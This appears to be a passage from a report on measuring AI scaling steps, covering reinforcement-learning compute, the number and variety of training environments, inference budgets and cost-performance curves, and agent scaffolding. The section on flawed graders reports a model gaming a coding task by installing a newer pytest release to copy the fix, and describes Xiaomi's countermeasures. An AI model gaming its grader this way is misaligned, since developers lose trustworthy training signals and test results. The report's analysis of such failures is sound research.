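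Improvements in pretraining also contributed to progress in 2026, since METR found that pretraining loss, which RL does not affect, had begun to fall much faster. Better pretraining may also make RL more productive. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering pretraining loss improved the results of later RL on Cursor's next model. Continued fast progress therefore does not prove that RL is still giving the same returns.

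The evidence supports a one-time period in which companies could multiply RL compute at little cost, but it does not show that the gains from RL have run out. As that period ends, increases in RL will also show up more clearly in total training compute.

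## The number and variety of reinforcement-learning environments

Reinforcement-learning (RL) compute does not measure which tasks a model trained on. Khatri and colleagues fitted their S-shaped curves mostly to training on mathematics and left different mixtures of training tasks to future work. A developer can spend the same compute on more attempts at familiar tasks or on many new kinds of task, and most experiments suggest that adding variety improves performance on unfamiliar work more. The number and variety of RL environments are therefore a separate input to a scaling step.

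### What an environment contains

An RL environment is a task setting with tools and an automatic grader. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a 2026 Epoch AI explainer. They distinguish the environment from the tasks in it. The environment, in their usage, is the set of actions a model can take and the files and software those actions affect. Each task has an instruction and a grader.

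Suppose a calendar program shows events on the wrong day after the clocks change. The environment is a copy of the program's code from just before somebody fixed the bug, on an isolated virtual computer with a terminal. The instruction describes the problem. The model reads the code, edits it, runs it and submits a repair. The grader runs tests the model has not seen. Some check that the bug is gone, and others check that the rest of the calendar still works.

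DeepSeek built tens of thousands of bug-fixing environments for the model described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It searched GitHub for bug reports paired with the changes that fixed them, and had an AI agent install the software each project needed. It kept an environment only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and caused no passing test to fail.

According to Barber and Denain's interviewees, a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A website replica costs about $20,000, and a good replica of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000, but one replica may support hundreds of tasks. AI can build simpler environments much more cheaply. In *EnvFactory* (2026), an open model took about three minutes and 223,000 tokens to build each environment.

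### How a bad grader spoils the training

The model learns from the grader's verdict even when the calendar's tests are flawed. The tests might require a function name that the instruction never mentioned, in which case the grader would reject correct repairs. They might also miss a case, and the grader would then accept a wrong repair.

Cheating is harder to prevent. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a task in which a model had to repair an old version of pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. The model installed a newer release and looked for the fix there. Training reinforces successes more strongly when they are rare, so a single copied fix among many honest failures would be reinforced especially strongly.

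Xiaomi deleted later versions of the code and leftover files that could reveal the answer, and cut off network access. It then had another AI agent search the environments for exploits. The agent found many that Xiaomi had not seen during training, and Xiaomi repaired the environments until the agent found no more. To check the tests, Xiaomi had a coding agent attempt each task four times and an auditing agent look for wrong solutions that passed and correct ones that failed.

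Flawed tasks also waste compute. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 of compute on each task during RL, more than most tasks cost to buy. Mechanize has a commercial interest in persuading customers to pay for quality, but a developer who buys a $200 task with a broken grader could still waste far more than the purchase price on compute.

### Two runs with the same compute

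Suppose the developer of the hypothetical Heron has 10^25 FLOP for RL and an average attempt uses 10^18, which is enough for 10 million attempts. The developer could divide them among 100 environments, all for repairing code, with 100,000 attempts in each, or among 10,000 environments in twenty domains, such as code repair, travel booking and accounting, with 1,000 attempts in each.

Two training runs could use the same number of FLOP but give one model a great deal of practice with a few programs and make the other handle thousands of different combinations of tools, data and feedback. If the second model then did much better in settings that neither had seen, a safety test designed for the first could be inadequate for the second.

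The larger plan is realistic. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes training in more than 10,000 environments across over 20 domains. For each domain, an automated system wrote more than 60 tools and the databases behind them. It then selected chains of connected tools and generated tasks that required them.

### What developers disclose

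DeepSeek's post-training has grown much larger as a share of its compute. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), post-training used 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 0.2%. A year later, the post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining.

DeepSeek summarises the training tasks for V3.2 as more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts, but the environment count covers only a small share of the tasks. The 1,827 environments are synthetic settings for general work, such as planning a trip within a budget, and they contain only 4,417 tasks. The other tasks use real tools: 50,275 involve web search, 24,667 involve software repair and 5,908 involve running code in a notebook. Counting each software-repair task as its own environment would raise the total from 1,827 to more than 26,000.

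Other developers use different units. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes RL for a coding agent across about 120,000 environments. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes a method for scaling coding environments to millions. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduces only 400 environments, but each is a program that can generate unlimited problems.

| Model or project | Reported environments | What one environment is |
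|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, general tasks | 1,827 | a synthetic setting with about 2.4 tasks on average |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, coding | tens of thousands | usually one bug in one version of a program |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | over 10,000 | a chain of tools with its databases |
| RLVE | 400 | a generator of unlimited problems of one type |

Much less is public about the leading American companies. Barber and Denain describe the market for environments as largely closed to outsiders. They cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. If Anthropic spent $1 billion at $200 to $2,000 per task, it would get between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. That sum is small next to the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research and development compute in 2026.

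Unusually, Xiaomi disclosed the cost of RL for MiMo-V2.6, which was $2.6 million for the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller. Of the larger model's RL cost, 43.8% went to generating attempts, 43.5% to updating the weights and 12.7% to grading. An outsider could use these figures to estimate the size of the run, but not how much its tasks differed from the previous run's.

### Experiments that vary the environments

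He, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained open models with 4 to 14 billion weights and separately varied the number of environments, tasks and attempts per task. When they varied environments or tasks, they kept the number of weight updates fixed and the number of tokens constant to within 4%.

In one comparison, all the models trained on 64 coding environments with the same amount of compute. A model trained on 64 variants of a single code repository solved 18.0% of tasks from repositories not used in training, while a model trained on eight variants of each of eight repositories solved 26.1%. Counting the environments would not have revealed this difference.

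He and colleagues described their results with the equation

loss = K × D^−α + L∞

Here the loss is −ln(success rate), D is the quantity that grows, and L∞ is the loss that remains however large D becomes. K sets the scale, and a larger exponent α means faster improvement. Doubling D removes a fraction 1 − 2^−α of the loss that growth in D can still remove:

| What doubles | Exponent α | Share of removable loss that disappears |
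|---|---|---|
| Separate worlds, such as repositories, apps or websites | 0.44 | 26% |
| Variants with different tools, rules or data structures | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | about 0.26 | 16% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 7% |
| Random variations of the content | 0.07 | 5% |

These exponents give a rough idea of what Heron's developer might gain by increasing the number of environments from 100 to 10,000. If every new environment were a separate world, the increase would remove 87% of the removable loss. If the new environments were only random variations of the old ones, it would remove 28%. Both figures extrapolate well beyond the range that He and colleagues tested.

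The effect on overall progress was more modest. In the largest comparison, a model trained with a varied mix succeeded on 51.3% of tasks, while one that used nearly all its budget on repeated attempts succeeded on 42.9%. The varied mix could have matched the lower score with about 0.6 times as much compute, so variety had the same effect as increasing compute by a factor of about 1.7. The gap grew with scale, from about one percentage point in the smallest runs to more than eight in the largest. The largest run used only about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of Heron's RL budget, and the gap might keep growing or level off at larger scales.

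Zeng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with reasoning puzzles. They trained each of four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, with the same training setup, and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 other environments. All four models did better with larger sets. A shortage of problems cannot explain this, because even one environment could generate as many as the training needed.

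In another test, Zeng and colleagues took a model that had stopped improving on its original training data and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average score on six outside benchmarks rose by 3.37 points after about 1,100 GPU-hours. Continuing the original training for 3,600 GPU-hours added 0.49 points. The new environments also adjusted their difficulty to the model's ability, so variety was not the only thing that changed.

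In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems in four environments generalised better to mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real programming problems. The two sets differed in source as well as variety, so the better generalisation may not be due to variety alone.

### When practice carries over to other tasks

A model can learn habits that work only in the environment where it was trained. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two models separately in each of five environments, including a shopping website, a search task and a simulated household. The models gained 41 to 51 points on average in the environment where they were trained, but only about 3 points in the others.

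Training in some environments hurt performance in others. After the larger model trained in BabyAI, a simple grid world, its score on the shopping site fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the model had come to rely on that list. Training on a mixture of all five environments gave more balanced performance, since a shortcut that works in one environment often fails in another.

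Robots show a similar pattern. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compared two ways to choose eight training tasks. Training with one object in eight scenes worked 6.6 percentage points better in new scenes, while training with eight objects in one scene each worked 9.4 points better on new objects. Adding scenes for a single object made the robot worse at handling other objects than it had been before training.

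DeepSeek found that the choice of domain could matter more than the number of tasks. RL on the synthetic general tasks alone substantially improved its model's scores on three tests of tool use, but RL on code and search alone did not. The general tasks make up only about 5% of the 85,000 tasks, so a developer could double the number of coding and search tasks without getting the same gain. DeepSeek did not claim that the comparison used equal compute.

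By contrast, Xiaomi's large coding run for MiMo-V2-Flash also improved the model's performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. Narrow training can therefore transfer widely in some models and on some tests, so the number of training domains does not reliably predict how broad the gains will be.

### When more environments add little

*Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding environments can make a model worse. The researchers collected 200 environments in which agents work from images, and gradually increased the number of types used for training while keeping total compute fixed. Performance rose and fell as types were added. Training on 30 selected environments could produce better results than training on the full set.

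Training in one environment can push the weights in a direction that hurts performance in another. Zhu and colleagues found that a model trained on a mixture of environments scored 10.7% lower on average than models trained in each environment separately. When they replaced the images with text descriptions but kept the tasks the same, the gap was only 1.3%. With a fixed budget, adding environments also leaves less practice in each one, which is a problem if the model needs a lot of practice before it succeeds at all.

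Some positive results are also small. *Forge* (2026) reports that training on ten types of task instead of three improved generalisation, even with 3.3 times less data per type. But the scores on unfamiliar tasks were 53.6 and 53.0, a difference too small to conclude much about variety.

People who buy and build environments have similar doubts about quantity. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many companies use AI to produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. An environment builder said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but that training on them transfers less well to other abilities. Zeng and colleagues tried using leading models to build their environments but had difficulty keeping the instructions clear and the graders reliable, so they made all 400 by hand.

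Synthetic environments can still be useful in the right proportion. He et al. estimated that, in an equal mix of real and synthetic environments, each synthetic one was worth about 0.71 of a real one. Performance fell 5% below that of real environments alone only when synthetic ones outnumbered real ones by about nine to one.

### Could a rule count environments?

A rule could require new safety tests when the number of RL environments rises by a set multiple. A developer could avoid the tests by putting thousands of tasks behind one interface and counting them as one environment. Conversely, automatic generation could raise the count a hundredfold without teaching the model much. He et al. measured a cost of $4.10 per environment for one generation method, so 10,000 environments would cost about $41,000.

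Environment counts can mislead even when nobody manipulates them. *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) describes a collection of about 15,000 environments drawn from only 146 software libraries, and cautions that the larger number does not necessarily indicate variety. Meituan could run up to 32,000 environments at once, so a count of running copies would differ from a count of distinct designs.

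He et al. used a stricter method for counting variants. Their software computes a signature from an environment's tools, the structure of its data, the effects of actions and how its grader works. A new random seed does not change the signature, which rules out the easiest way to inflate the count. But a change in the format of the test results can change it, even if the task stays almost the same. Counting separate repositories, apps and websites would be closer to what mattered most in their experiments, though a developer could still choose many that closely resemble each other.

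The number of domains is harder to inflate by generating copies, but it depends on where developers draw the boundaries. Xiaomi groups the environments for MiMo-V2.6 into four domains, one of which covers many kinds of professional work. Meituan reports more than 20 domains, but its training was not necessarily five times as varied. Xiaomi also varied the scaffolding around the model during training, which a count of domains does not measure.

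Zhu and colleagues propose measuring the abilities that environments require. They collected 40 attempts in each environment and had GPT-5 break them down into reusable skills, such as identifying a target's position. The 200 environments covered 72 core abilities, and the selected 30 covered all 72. This method can identify redundant environments, but the result depends on how finely the labelling model divides the skills. To compare counts from different years, a regulator would have to use the same model and instructions each time.

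A rule could also measure how far new tasks are from earlier training tasks. Software can compare the task descriptions, but a developer could reword a familiar task to make it look new, and similar descriptions can hide different skills. Distance is also the same in both directions, so it cannot represent transfer that is stronger in one direction than the other. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, training the larger model on search raised its shopping score by 18 points, while training it on shopping raised its search score by only 2 points.

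A more informative record would show the number of separate environments in a run, the number of tasks and attempts in each, and the share of compute spent on each domain. The developer could also record the old model's success rate in each new environment before training. A low rate would suggest the tasks demand something new, but it could also mean the grader is broken, so an auditor would need to check a sample of the tasks by hand.

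## Inference compute and capability as a curve of score against cost

Extra reinforcement learning and new environments change a model's weights, but a developer can also leave the weights alone and use more compute each time the model runs. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of finishing hacking exercises that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With a limit of 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on exercises that take about 14 hours. That is a sevenfold change with no new training, compared with the threefold change in the hypothetical Heron. A test score is therefore incomplete without the token budget, and a developer who wants to measure the size of a scaling step has to compare the two systems over a range of budgets.

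### Ways to spend more on the same weights

A model can reason for longer before it answers. If it has tools, it can also run its code, read the error message and try again. Researchers call this serial spending because each step builds on the last. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on very long runs it periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary.

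The same money can instead pay for many separate attempts, from which somebody picks the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 5%, ten independent attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one success, and a hundred have a 99.4% chance. Real gains are usually smaller, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Developers also need a way to pick out the right answer. If the task is to pass a set of tests, a program can check each attempt. Otherwise, developers take the most common answer or have another model judge the attempts.

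Search combines serial and parallel compute. The model proposes several next steps, a checker scores them, and the software continues only from the most promising. This reduces the compute used on bad starts, but a poor checker can discard the right path early.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, is an early example. According to figures quoted by METR (2026) in a note on measuring agents, it solved almost nothing on the first try, over 15% of problems with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. The second thousandfold increase only about doubled the score. Bradley Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that the share of problems with at least one right answer kept rising as the number of attempts grew 10,000-fold. But where no program could check the answers, the usual methods of choosing among them stopped improving after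 several hundred attempts.

If extra inference raises scores, a developer can use it to make up for less training. Before reasoning models, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that 10 to 100 times as much inference compute could replace about 10 times as much training compute. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked this against newer models in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, using GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached 70% with 111,300 tokens, while the best trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the exchange rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25x, but these token counts imply about 14x. The difference in inference compute is probably even smaller, because models trained with less compute tend to be smaller and use less compute per token.

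Extra inference tokens can make up for less training compute only up to a point. If each tenfold cut in training compute requires 14 times as many tokens, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need about 3,000 times as many tokens to match one trained with 10^27. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off at some number of tokens in every half-year period, though this number was usually higher for newer models.

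The rate also depends on the task. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss-120b with about nine times as much compute as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, a test of tool use, the smaller model gained more.

Developers also make the opposite trade: they train models that are smaller, and on more text, than would be ideal for the training budget, because small models are cheaper to run. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that model size, relative to that ideal, halves about every 15 months. Two models with equal training compute can therefore differ a good deal in cost per answer.

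### Tests with larger budgets

Larger token budgets used to raise costs with little benefit, because models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), written with the security company Irregular, found that this had begun to change with models released in November 2025. Recent models could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those typical of cyber tests. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

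Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the illustrative example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Going from 2 to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each would add about 5.4 points. A company that set its threshold for danger at 20% would find the model below it in the first test and above it in the second.

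To see whether this held outside hacking, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five other benchmarks. They gave each model a far larger budget than usual, let it summarise its own work, and allowed it to submit new answers repeatedly. The gains varied greatly:

| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
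|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench (work in a computer terminal) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

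The gains in software are small partly because testers already allow large budgets there. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, even a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result comes from only twelve problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

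The gain from repeated submissions also depends on whether the model gets feedback. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A hacker can get such feedback by seeing whether a break-in worked, but someone who asks a question they don't know the answer to can't tell the model whether its answer is right.

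McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten short ones at the same total cost, counting the ten as a success if any was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, it raised the score only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models scored higher with the single long run.

### How a fixed budget distorts comparisons

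Longer tasks need more tokens. In AISI's and METR's tests, the fewest tokens with which any model solved a task grew roughly as the human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Under a fixed token limit, models run out on the longest tasks first, and the failure looks the same as a lack of ability. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget under 30 million tokens.

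The token budget also affects estimates of the pace of progress, because newer models gain more from large budgets. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in task length was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that task length doubled every 4.7 months at the 2.5 million limit. A trend 60% steeper would double it in just under three months.

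Even so, AISI has kept the lower limit for some tests. Without it, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. The limit keeps the models comparable, but the results understate what they can do.

Heron's developer faces a simpler version of the same problem. The new version finishes 6-hour jobs instead of 2-hour ones, but it also has twice as long to reason. If the old version could do 3-hour jobs with that much time, then the extra time accounts for a 1.5x gain and the new training for 2x. The developer can separate the two gains only by rerunning the old version with the doubled reasoning time.

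### The cost-performance curve

In his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the AI researcher Noam Brown argues that single scores hide trends that matter for safety. He proposes evaluating models with curves of performance against compute, and wants companies' safety frameworks to account for high but realistic spending.

A curve of score against cost plots the score on the vertical axis and the money or compute used per task on the horizontal axis. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so equal distances multiply the amount used by the same factor. The curve should show the best score available for each amount, whatever method produces it. If one long run scores 48% for $10 and ten short runs with a checker score 50% for the same total, the curve should pass through 50% at $10.

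Take two hypothetical models:

| Cost per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 50% |
| $10 | 50% | 60% |
| $100 | 60% | 70% |

B scores 10 percentage points more than A at every cost, so the step from A to B is 10 points when measured vertically. The step is 10x when measured horizontally, because B reaches 50% for $1 and 60% for $10, while A needs $10 and $100 to reach the same scores.

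The two readings are related through the slope. If both curves are straight and parallel on the logarithmic chart, and each tenfold increase in spending adds *m* points, a vertical gap of *g* points gives

horizontal step = 10^(g/m)

Here *g* and *m* are both 10, so the step is 10x. For the same 10-point gap, the step would be 3.2x if each tenfold increase added 20 points, and 100,000x if it added 2. Where the curves are nearly flat, a small error in the scores can change the horizontal reading by a large factor.

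Sometimes the horizontal reading does not exist. If A's line continued, it would reach B's 70% at $1,000 per task, but if it levels off at 60%, B can do something that A could not do at any price. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly in this way, by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, while token savings were less consistent.

Vertical readings can also mislead, because they understate gains near the top of the scale. Going from 90% to 99% adds only 9 points but removes nine-tenths of the failures, so on a long chain of tasks it matters far more than going from 40% to 49%. METR suggests plotting −log10(1 − *p*) in such cases, where *p* is the chance of success. This counts the "nines" of reliability, so 90% becomes 1 and 99% becomes 2.

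### When the curves cross

Suppose the developer of model A releases model C instead, which is worse on small budgets but gains more from large ones:

| Cost per task | Model A | Model C | Vertical step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 30% | −10 points |
| $10 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| $100 | 60% | 70% | +10 points |

A tester with a $10 budget would report no step. Along the cost axis, C needs 3.2 times as much money as A to reach 40%, but A needs 3.2 times as much as C to reach 60%. Any average of these figures depends on how the tester weights each budget.

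Curves of score against cost do cross in practice. In an appendix to *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord points out that OpenAI's o1 did better on METR's tasks than the later o3 and GPT-5 when all three had few tokens. The curves for people and AI agents can cross too. METR (2026) compared them on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that human contributors need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement, then gave agents more than $10,000 to spend. The best agents made cheap early gains and then slowed down, while people kept improving at about the same rate. METR uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the budget at which the two curves cross. Its estimates of this budget, which depend on a rough value for the contributors' time, ranged from $0 to $3,000.

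Both ends of the curve matter for safety. The expensive end shows what a government or a large criminal group could do with the model, and the cheap end shows what almost anyone could do. In the example, C is less useful than A to a poor attacker but more useful to a rich one.

### Who publishes these curves

ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle tests for AI, plots score against cost per task. On its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a line joins each model's results at different reasoning settings. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by researchers at Princeton University, also plots accuracy against cost.

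Published results for Anthropic's Opus models give only lower bounds on the size of the step. ARC Prize (2025) reported that Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 test at $2.20 per task. For Opus 4.8, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at three settings: 62.2% at $1.68, 71.7% at $2.39 and 72.1% at $2.74. At $2.20, the vertical step is at least 24.6 points, since Opus 4.8 already scored 62.2% for less. The horizontal step is at least 1.3x and could be far larger, because none of the three settings was cheap enough to bring Opus 4.8's score down to 37.6%. The top of the curve is also missing, because runs at the maximum setting timed out.

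Developers publish some curves of their own. After one of its models disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, OpenAI (2026) ran its models on the problem again with varying amounts of inference compute and charted how often they succeeded. Other curves, like OpenAI's charts for o1, have no numbers on the compute axis.

Logarithmic axes can also make expensive progress look cheap, as Ord warns in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025). Model A's line is straight, but the first 10 points add $9 to the cost per task and the next 10 add $90.

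ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games, counts the actions a player takes as well as the money spent, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the action counts with a human baseline. R&D World reports that Astra, using software from OpenAI that managed its context, took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. That run cost $18,817, so a model that takes few actions can still be expensive to run.

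### Changing prices and unfinished curves

Most published curves use the price that a developer charges, which may be well above or below what the computation costs. If the developer of model A cut its price tenfold, A would match model B at 50% for $1 and 60% for $10 without any new training. The two would differ only at $100, where B scores 70% and A might have levelled off.

Plotting tokens instead of dollars removes the effect of price cuts, but tokens from different models take different amounts of computation. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The step was almost 9x in tokens but only about 3x in dollars, because each GPT-5.2 token cost more.

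Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, through better models, hardware and software. Ruiloba Portilla found a median fall of 73x a year in the cost of running one benchmark index. The weighted average was 32,000x, or 27x without one capability level distorted by the very expensive o1. Costs are clearly falling, but the rate is uncertain. An ability that costs $100 per attempt when a model is released may cost $10 or less a year later, and a safety test limited to what users can afford at release would miss it.

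Many tests also stop while the score is still rising, so their results are only lower bounds. McFadyen and colleagues set a limit of 10 million tokens on Terminal-Bench, and all six models were still gaining more than a point per tenfold increase in budget when they reached it. The same was true of all ten models tested on a set of hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens.

Single runs are fairly cheap, but the cost adds up over many runs. AISI paid about $10 on average for a run of up to 50 million tokens, and never more than $60. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 per model, and testing a second reasoning setting or a larger token limit would add to that.

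Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of attempts with a $1 budget, 25% with $5 and 40% with $20. The cost per success is $50, $20 and $50 respectively. The $5 budget is the best value, but a tester who stopped there would miss the rise from 25% to 40%. Cost per success is a good guide to what an attacker would choose to spend, but not to the most the model can do.

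### Does recent progress come from higher spending?

If new models score higher mainly because more money is spent on each task, progress should slow as the cost approaches that of hiring a person. Ord found some evidence for this in a METR chart of task length against cost. He defined a model's hourly cost as the cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need for that task.

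At the task lengths where each model was cheapest per hour, costs ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Costs rose steeply beyond those lengths. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on 2-hour tasks, so making the task 2.7 times as long raised the total cost about 25-fold, from $10 to $240. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour.

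Ord had also quantified his claim that reinforcement learning helps mostly by making longer reasoning productive. He attributed 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92% of the gain on a mathematics test to the extra tokens.

Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replies in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that bills also rise because models take on bigger jobs. Greenblatt would measure spending as a share of what a person would cost for the same job. Suppose an old model does a one-hour job for $4 and a new one does a four-hour job for $16. At $120 an hour, a person would cost $120 and $480, so both models cost about 3% of the human price. The bill has quadrupled, but the share hasn't changed, so the developer could repeat the gain without getting any closer to the cost of human labour. If the new model cost $160 instead,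 the share would be 33%. Much of the improvement would then come from spending a larger share of the human price, and that share has little room left to grow.

Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the cheaper kind, with exceptions such as the work behind AI's gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The curves in Redwood Research's essay use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but aren't evidence of which kind of progress happened.

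METR's records of individual runs support Greenblatt's view. Successful runs on tasks near a model's 50% horizon cost roughly 3% of what a human would cost, and this share has not risen in newer models. The horizon also doubles about every three months, whether spending is unlimited or capped at 1/32 of human cost. These figures may make the models look more cost-effective than they are, since at any given task length they probably succeed more often on the cheaper tasks. But Ord's method overstates their costs. He divided the spending limit needed to reach a given horizon by the length of that horizon, but that limit must also cover successes on much longer tasks, which help to raise the estimated horizon. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, while Ord's method implies a budget of more than $10.

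Ord called his evidence moderate. It covered few models, and METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of the expensive o1. His warning still applies to models run close to their plateau, where a little more ability costs a great deal. On typical tasks, though, if a model costs 3% of a person's wage, its user can spend about thirty times more before a person becomes cheaper. Where the curve is still rising, as in AISI's hacking tests, anyone with access to the model could achieve a scaling step by spending that money, without training anything.

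## Tools, scaffolding and teams of agents around unchanged weights

A user can also take a scaling step by changing the software around a model. In ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5*, a results page from July 2026, Anthropic's model scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. NVIDIA then ran the same model inside its own agent software and reached 100%. Nobody had retrained the model, so the size of this step would be zero on any measure of training.

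### What each part of an agent loop adds

Most agent software runs a loop in which the model plans, calls a tool, reads the result, stores notes and tries again. A shopkeeper might ask such an agent why last month's sales don't match the bank deposits.

The model first writes a plan to load both records, match each sale to a deposit and explain what is left over. This keeps later actions tied to the goal. For the same reason, AutoGPT, an early agent program that Davidson and colleagues describe, had GPT-4 write, rank and save sub-tasks.

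The model calls a tool by writing a short program, which the scaffolding runs. Tools supply information or precision that the weights lack. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that could use a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge.

The scaffolding then adds the program's output to the text the model reads. If the output shows 14 sales with no deposit, the model can drop a wrong guess instead of building on it. The agents in Frieder's (2026) *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* learn games this way, by guessing a rule, making a few moves to test it, and recording the outcome.

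Notes matter because a model keeps nothing between calls except what the software gives back to it. The shopkeeper's agent might save the line "card payments arrive two days late". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tested how memory affected GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens because it no longer had to work out the game again at each move.

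Finally, the agent allows for the two-day delay, reruns its program and stops when the totals match. Retrying depends on the earlier parts, because the agent wouldn't know it had failed without the result and might fail the same way again without notes.

Some models now build parts of the loop themselves. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code during a maze game, Astra wrote separate programs for pathfinding, combat and moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

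### A price in training compute

Davidson and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure how much techniques applied after training improve a model. They used the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would give the same improvement. Their 2023 survey has five categories: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning and some of the tool techniques changed the weights, but they typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

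| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | unchanged | changed |
| Looking up similar text in a database | about 43 on one text collection, almost none on two others | up to 1.1x | changed |
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on two others | 5x to 50x | unchanged |
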